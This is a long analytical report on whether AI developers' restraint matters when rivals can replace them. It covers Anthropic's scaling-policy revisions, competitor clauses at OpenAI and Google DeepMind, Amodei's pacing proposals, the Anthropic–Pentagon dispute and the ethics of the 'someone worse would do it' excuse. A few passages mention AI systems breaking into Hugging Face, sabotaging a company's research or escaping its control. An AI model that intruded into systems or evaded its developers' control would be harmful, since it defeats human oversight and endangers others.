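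In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version broadened this exception to cover any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, but many people thought the promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them.

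Other companies copied Anthropic's policy. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies built similar filters against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks. The frameworks also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is good evidence that a developer can lead by example when others can follow without giving up much. It is weaker evidence about pausing, the most demanding promise in the policy, which Anthropic had not had to keep.

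On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0. It argued mainly that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that responsible developers "would lose their ability to do safety research". The company also gave practical reasons. Tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so their results were a weak argument for action by others. Governments had moved slowly. One company alone might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND described as "currently not possible".

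According to Fudan University, Anthropic claims in another report only that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. That milder claim is easier to defend, and Gan's model supports it: one laboratory acting alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. But a pause that achieves little backfires only if the company also loses a lot of influence to more dangerous rivals. The policy doesn't estimate how much a pause would achieve or how much influence the company would lose.

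In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund, who were also critical at first, argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. They say the company won't have the same effect by reporting high risk while carrying on. They also worry that other companies will use the change to excuse weakening their own promises.

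Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new version more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think being honest about constraints is better than retaining a promise the company would not fulfil. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and the company promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

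The new policy also changed what Anthropic does by default when it is unsure about its rivals. Before 2026, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could relax them if a competitor was careless. Now it starts from weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Developers keep much of their work secret, so the default may apply often.

### What Anthropic promises when rivals are close

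The conditions appear in Appendix A of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
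| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A careless competitor is close behind or level | Nothing specific | No |

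Anthropic sets a high bar for calling a model "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. Some of Anthropic's promises apply whatever rivals do, such as keeping the current protections against chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep these promises.

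Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and considers any lead over three months significant. It can then delay for at most three months, unless its rival slows down too. The delay does slow Anthropic down, but it ends before the rival catches up, so Anthropic risks little of its influence.

The second promise depends on every competitor that has a highly capable model or will soon have one, so a single careless company releases Anthropic from its promise to delay. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four are is only 41 per cent. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about all of them, and it acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to tell whether a situation applies.

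Under the third promise, Anthropic agrees to follow a competitor in a small race to the top by copying its safeguards. The promise excludes safeguards that would burden Anthropic more than they burden the competitor, so it is weakest when copying would require a real sacrifice.

The objection to self-restraint is strongest when a careless rival is close. In that situation, Anthropic neither promises a delay nor rules one out. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a statement to the February version of its policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix does not cover. It explained that it had always been free to pause and was only making this clearer. The statement gives outsiders no test for whether Anthropic has considered a pause strongly enough.

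Some models of AI competition favour more restraint than this. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when one of two evenly matched rivals pauses, the pause backfires only if the other's AI is more than about 1.6 times as dangerous. Anthropic would therefore have to show how much more dangerous its competitors are, and its policy requires some of that work. If the company justifies going ahead partly by the risks from others, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the justification, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

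These checks make it harder for Anthropic to use a vague claim about rivals as an excuse, but the company still writes the reports and decides what to leave out of the public version. Williams and Freund call this "grading its own homework". Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, though the trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026. Williams and Freund add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by then.

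### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". First it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

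OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old policy in that the strict requirements apply until a rival gives OpenAI a reason to relax them. It is narrower in one respect, because a competitor must have released a system, whereas Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply when a competitor was only about to cross a threshold.

The check on overall risk is weaker than it appears if several companies use it. Suppose a careless release creates a 10 per cent chance of severe harm, and four other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding one percentage point. Each could argue that its addition was not meaningful, but together they would raise the risk to 14 per cent. The promise to stay more protective than the careless rival does not prevent this, because a company could keep it while weakening its safeguards considerably.

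Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the framework, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The clause may therefore change or disappear.

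OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This restraint avoids the usual objection, because OpenAI would cede decisions to a project it considers careful. It would also leave one fewer company in the race. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and a company that believes it is the most careful may never find one that does.

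Google DeepMind made its restraint conditional a year before Anthropic's rewrite. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers use them. It presented these safeguards as recommendations to the industry and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Anthropic followed much the same reasoning in 2026 when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

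This reasoning suits some dangers better than others. If three companies have equally capable models and one has weak security, a thief will steal from that one, so better security at the other two achieves little. Likewise, a would-be poisoner who gets no help from one chatbot can try another. In both cases the replacement rate is close to one. But if a company's own AI system sabotages its research or escapes its control, the harm adds to any that rivals cause. Preventing this makes everyone safer even if competitors remain careless, provided the precaution does not put the company so far behind that a more dangerous one takes over.

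### What Amodei would do alone

Amodei's essays of September and November 2026 deal more directly with which sacrifices one company can make alone. In September he called for pacing and proposed three steps. In the first, Anthropic would act by itself and give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. This would need government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

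The first step would make it possible to verify the restraint that the other two require. Amodei said he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He wanted to slow down now because current models offer plenty to study, and he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that these proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. He also doubts that evaluators can be independent without government enforcement. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Evaluators who earn far less than the Anthropic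 staff they work beside may end up applying for jobs there, and if the company's funders pay them well, they have a different conflict of interest.

By the time of the November essay, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. In the essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require them at every frontier company, along with risk assessments and testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. Under the proposal, the government could also block dangerous models, and complying with the law would not protect companies from lawsuits. The legislation would provide the enforcement that Karpf found missing. It would not remove his concern about a company helping to write its own rules, though a rule that suits the company proposing it can still be good for safety.

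Amodei also proposed a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Developers would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to make future models more capable. Anthropic committed to a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. So the company would accept a wait four to six times as long if the law bound its competitors too. In the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

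*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

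Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. All these figures are medians with wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also rests on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the car needs to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, an assumption he considers optimistic. The waits would then add up to 84 days, less than a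 quarter of one of the extra years Amodei hoped for. Anthropic could reply that the wait is a first step and a test of whether the method works. Lifland agrees that practising it is useful.

These measures are too small to show how much a long pause would hurt a developer. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't see the wait as a disaster, although shares can rise for many reasons.

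Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China refused, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, so on his view a short delay that uses up part of the American lead is enough. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so a short delay would not be enough.

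Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by staying at the front, Anthropic encourages rivals not only to copy its safety practices but also to build superintelligence faster. He believes the harm outweighs the benefit because he thinks even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can still influence others from behind, though less powerfully. Anthropic could slow down more than it has and still influence its rivals if second place preserves most of that influence, but the case for keeping up is stronger if rivals stop listening to a company once it falls behind. Amodei's recollections about recruitment don't settle which is true.

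## What followed when AI companies and their staff refused or held back?

AI companies have sometimes turned down work or held back a model on principle, and some of their employees have resigned. These episodes show who took over and how quickly. They are weaker evidence on whether the cause ended up worse off, because there are few of them and nobody can observe what would have happened if the company or employee had chosen differently.

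### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That autumn the department told Anthropic to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

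Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Here the customer itself was making the replacement argument. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

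Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI reached a deal on 27 February to put its models on the military's classified networks, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's position. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the Pentagon and OpenAI had begun working on an alternative while the talks with Anthropic were failing. Google and xAI soon signed similar agreements, so the replacement rate for classified work in general was close to one.

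It is harder to say whether the new suppliers will do what Anthropic would not. OpenAI published some of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI may not independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
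| Other uses | Most restrictions dropped | All lawful purposes |
| Enforcement | By contract only | By contract, and by OpenAI's own filters and staff |

OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker than a ban because it applies only where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the government can't loosen the limits by changing them.

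The surveillance terms in OpenAI's deal became stricter after critics questioned the original version. On 2 March OpenAI added language covering personal data bought from commercial sources, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The terms would probably have attracted much less attention if Anthropic had not refused, so its refusal may have improved OpenAI's deal.

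OpenAI may also be better able to enforce its limits. The district court found that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions. OpenAI says it can use software that it runs and updates itself to check compliance, and that its engineers will work alongside military staff.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents obtained through a lawsuit. The government had blacked out the entire oversight section of OpenAI's February agreement. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks.

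The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a document that described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

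There is also no public evidence that the military has used any of the new suppliers' models for the two purposes that Anthropic ruled out. A company's ban can also fail without a change of supplier. TechRadar reports that in 2023, when OpenAI still prohibited military use, the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, whose service had different rules.

Some supporters of the Pentagon deny that decisions passed to a less scrupulous actor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of essential military AI should not keep control over its lawful uses. On this view, an elected government took back a decision that was its own. Someone could agree that the government should decide and still think that surveillance law is out of date.

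### What Anthropic lost and gained

The contract, worth $200 million over two years, amounted to at most 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which the company put at $14 billion in mid-February. The government's retaliation threatened much more of its revenue. Anthropic told the district court that, if the measures took full effect, it could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

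More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. An injunction on 26 March then suspended most of the measures. By September, Anthropic was saying the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic has not published a breakdown.

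Anthropic gained other customers after the bans. The Claude app reached the top of Apple's American download chart the next day, and by early April the company's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion. Revenue had already risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion before the dispute became a crisis. It grew by roughly 7 per cent a week over that period and roughly 10 per cent a week afterwards. The refusal could explain the faster growth, but so could the stronger model Anthropic released in February or the fast-rising demand for its coding tools.

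The government's lawyers cited Anthropic's rising valuation as a sign that the company had suffered little. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case, replied that the rise reflected the injunction. The valuation is therefore poor evidence of how much a refusal harms a company when no court steps in.

There is even less evidence on recruitment. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and some filed a court brief on its side. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon deal. These reactions suggest that the refusal raised Anthropic's standing among people it might want to hire, but nobody has published how many people joined because of it.

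Anthropic also kept some influence over the government that had blacklisted it. In April it offered agencies access to Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking abilities, and Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the NSA and NASA had begun using it. This fits Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier, since the government had a reason to keep talking to a company whose model it wanted. It also suggests that a company in that position could refuse more and still keep some influence.

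### How two opposite rulings can both stand

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She set aside one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban. The department could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains how the laws differ. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or maliciously alter a system. The appeals court read a broader 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the department needs, whatever the motive.

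The majority held that the 2018 law applied even if Anthropic's intentions were noble, because the company trains restrictions into each new version of Claude. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Congress had also given their court the sole power to review designations under the 2018 law, so Lin could not have struck down the one made under it. As a result, civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may do other business with Anthropic, but the Department of War can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them.

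The two courts' accounts of the government's motives are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, also reports the majority's view that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks.

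A company that refuses quietly may lose only the contract if Lin is right, but if the appeals court is right, the refusal is enough to get it excluded. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would then face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation. Every supplier would have more to lose by holding back, and a replacement would be more likely to accept the terms. In most of the markets discussed earlier, by contrast, the customer goes elsewhere.

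On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because, in three major cases since 2018, it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

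### Google and Project Maven

More time has passed since Google decided to leave Project Maven, a military project that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

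Other companies kept the Maven project going after Google left. Palantir, a data analysis company that openly seeks military work, became the main contractor, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven system, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Palantir's terms suited the Pentagon better than Google's had, because Palantir had made no pledge about weapons comparable to Google's.

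Google's rivals did not follow its example. In October 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Brad Smith of Microsoft both said publicly that their companies would keep supplying the military. In 2026 OpenAI at least claimed to share Anthropic's limits, perhaps because many of its staff supported them.

Withdrawing from Maven cost Google little relative to its size. Staff had forecast in internal emails that the work might grow to $250 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of the company's 2018 revenue. Google also gave up any say in how Maven developed, though a supplier of image recognition may not have had much. The withdrawal did not shut Google out of military work, and by 2022 it was one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

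Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that a global competition for leadership in AI was under way and that democracies should lead. Their reasoning is close to the argument that restraint hands decisions to worse actors. Five months later Google signed one of the $200 million contracts.

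The pledge lasted less than seven years, and Maven grew throughout. The employees had stopped Google's involvement, which many of them wanted for its own sake, but had not measurably slowed the military's use of AI. Their power inside Google also seems to have faded. When employees protested in 2024 against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google fired about 50 of them and kept the contract.

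### Models held back

After a laboratory held back a model in the three cases below, someone else released a comparable one within nine months.

| Model and developer | Ready or announced | First comparable release by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI | February 2019 | A copy by two graduate students, August 2019 | 6 months |
| First Claude, Anthropic | Spring 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 6 to 9 months |
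| Mythos, Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 16 days |

OpenAI at first published only a small version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce disinformation. Two graduate students at Brown University then built and released their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did the company little harm and probably didn't prevent much misuse, though it gave researchers some time to study how to detect machine-written text.

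Anthropic gave up more by holding back the first version of Claude in 2022. It had trained the model by that spring but kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and by one estimate it had 100 million users within two months. Anthropic released Claude the following March and spent years with a much smaller share of the consumer market.

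The race started anyway, so Anthropic's restraint delayed it by months at most. But Anthropic stayed at the frontier, and by 2026 its models were among the strongest available. Releasing a chatbot first mattered less than it seemed to in early 2023. It is also unclear how many people would have used Claude if Anthropic had released it first, since the company was small and had little computing power.

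Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built. They founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Families later sued the company, saying its chatbots had harmed their children. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought both men back after three years. Google's restraint had led people with the skills to build such a chatbot to leave and release one elsewhere.

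The main case from 2026 is Mythos, a model that Anthropic judged too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic instead gave access to selected companies and public bodies that could use it to find and repair weaknesses. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just over two weeks later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the two models performed about equally well on its hacking tests.

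Sixteen days is very little time to repair the world's software, but the defenders gained more than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards against hacking, so an attacker could not simply use all of its abilities. The time until criminals can get an equally capable model without working safeguards matters more. Downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, usually trail the best models by some months.

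OpenAI had presumably been developing GPT-5.5 for months, so its release was probably not a response to Anthropic's caution. The case mainly shows how close behind a rival was. The pauses in training that OpenAI and Anthropic announced later in 2026 are too recent to judge in the same way.

### Staff who left OpenAI in 2024

Employees who object to a company's course can leave or push for change from within. At OpenAI, some of the best-placed critics had tried to use their formal power before they left. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

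Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. They had led a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and put John Schulman, one of its founders, in charge of alignment research. He left for Anthropic three months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune in August that about half of the company's roughly 30 people working on long-term AI safety had gone.

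These departures fit Hirschman's worry that the people who care most leave first. OpenAI lost experienced staff who could have objected to later decisions. But most of the critics seem to have lost much of their influence before they resigned, so comparing their influence at its peak with what they had after leaving would exaggerate the effect of resigning.

Some of them gained influence elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, another frontier developer, within weeks to lead similar research. Sutskever founded a company that aims to build safe superintelligence, which added a competitor to the field.

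Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose that much was a credibility-enhancing display. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and let him keep the shares. He then founded the AI Futures Project, whose scenario of rapid AI progress reached a wide audience, including Vice-President JD Vance. He probably has more influence over public debate than he had as an employee, but less over OpenAI's daily decisions.

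These prominent people are not typical. A junior researcher who resigns may attract no attention, and the company may fill the post within a month with someone who has fewer doubts.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Staff who stay to press for change can also lose their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, which reported both sides' accounts, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

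The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The investigation's evidence is not public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

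Before October, the three could raise concerns inside the company, and Korbak also had a direct line to an evaluator whose findings OpenAI might act on. They have since lost that access and gained public attention, but after two months it is too early to say what they can do with that attention. The effect on their former colleagues may matter more. If employees conclude that talking candidly to an evaluator is risky, outside evaluation will become less useful, even at companies that have promised to allow it.

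## Is "someone worse would do it" a good reason or an excuse?

Researchers who stay at a company they distrust and companies that stay in a race they consider dangerous often argue that someone worse would take their place. Philosophers disagree about whether this justifies taking part, even when it is true. Economists have tested how readily people use a similar argument when they stand to gain from it.

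### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry but can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but says that if George refuses, the post will go to a chemist with no such scruples, who would pursue the research with more zeal.

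Utilitarians judge an act by its results for everyone's well-being, so they would tell George to take the job, which would leave his family better off and delay the weapons. Williams doubted this answer because he thought it ignored George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between what people do and the convictions they have built their lives around. Under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would then have to drop his commitments whenever someone else was ready to do worse, and Williams thought a person who lived that way would hardly have commitments at all.

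The obvious objection is that the people those weapons might kill have more at stake than George does. If he refuses, some of them may die so that he can keep his conscience clear. Williams replied in a later essay that a person who acts with integrity is not thinking about his own integrity. George refuses because of what the weapons do, and only someone mainly concerned with his own virtue would be self-indulgent. This answers the charge against George's motives, but it does not help the victims. Williams's argument also depends on what George is committed to. The job violates his convictions if he cares most about not making weapons, but he could take it with his integrity intact if he cares most about there being fewer of them.

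Williams stipulated that the rival would get the job if George refused, but real people have to guess how likely that is. Even if the rival would do twice as much harm as George, refusing reduces the expected harm as long as the laboratory has less than an even chance of filling the post. George would also have to work slowly enough to make a difference but well enough to keep his job, because the laboratory could still replace him with the keener rival.

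### Dirty hands

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, took a middle position in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). He imagined a decent candidate who can win an election only by promising a corrupt local party boss control over school building contracts. Walzer thought the candidate's supporters would hope that he in particular would make the deal, "precisely because he has scruples about it". But he thought the deal would still be wrong and the candidate should feel guilty about it.

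Critics call this incoherent, since a person who has done the best thing available has nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer replied that a good reason for breaking a moral rule does not cancel the rule. Someone who breaks a promise because of an emergency still owes the other person an explanation, and perhaps compensation.

A more practical objection is that anybody can do as they like and claim to feel guilty about it. Walzer shared this worry. He was dissatisfied with Weber's tragic politician, whose suffering is private, and preferred the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who accept that they must die for having killed. He admitted that no comparable authority exists to punish politicians. Still, on his view, a company that says it must reluctantly take part in something dangerous should accept a penalty or limit that outsiders can see.

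### If refusing would change nothing

People often make a weaker claim than George's colleague did, namely that someone just as bad would do it. Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined this claim in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). Glover judged acts largely by their results, so he accepted that if refusing would change nothing, its results give no reason to refuse. But he thought people often overlook side effects. For example, a refusal may encourage others to refuse, and taking part may weaken a person's resistance to the next request.

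Glover also attacked the idea that a contribution can be too small to matter. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. If each bandit empties one bowl, each has plainly done wrong. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still go hungry, though none of them can notice the difference any one bandit makes. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager.

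Glover's argument does not deal with replacement. If a spare bandit is ready to replace anyone who drops out, one bandit's refusal leaves the villagers just as hungry. Judged by results alone, a bandit who knew this, and whose refusal would inspire nobody, would do nothing wrong by joining in. Since the same is true of all the others, the villagers could have their lunch stolen without anybody having wronged them. A defender of Glover can say that such certainty is very rare, and that people who claim to have it are usually overlooking something.

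Derek Parfit offered a different answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman's shot made a difference to whether he died. Parfit argued that an act can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. This explains why both gunmen are guilty, but it is less useful to someone like George, who controls only his own actions and wants to know whether refusing to take part would save anyone.

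### How people use the excuse

A common form of the argument is the replacement excuse, which justifies a harmful act by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives examples. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, told members of parliament who wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries" with fewer scruples. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal losses at the energy company Enron, said that the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but added that this did not excuse him.

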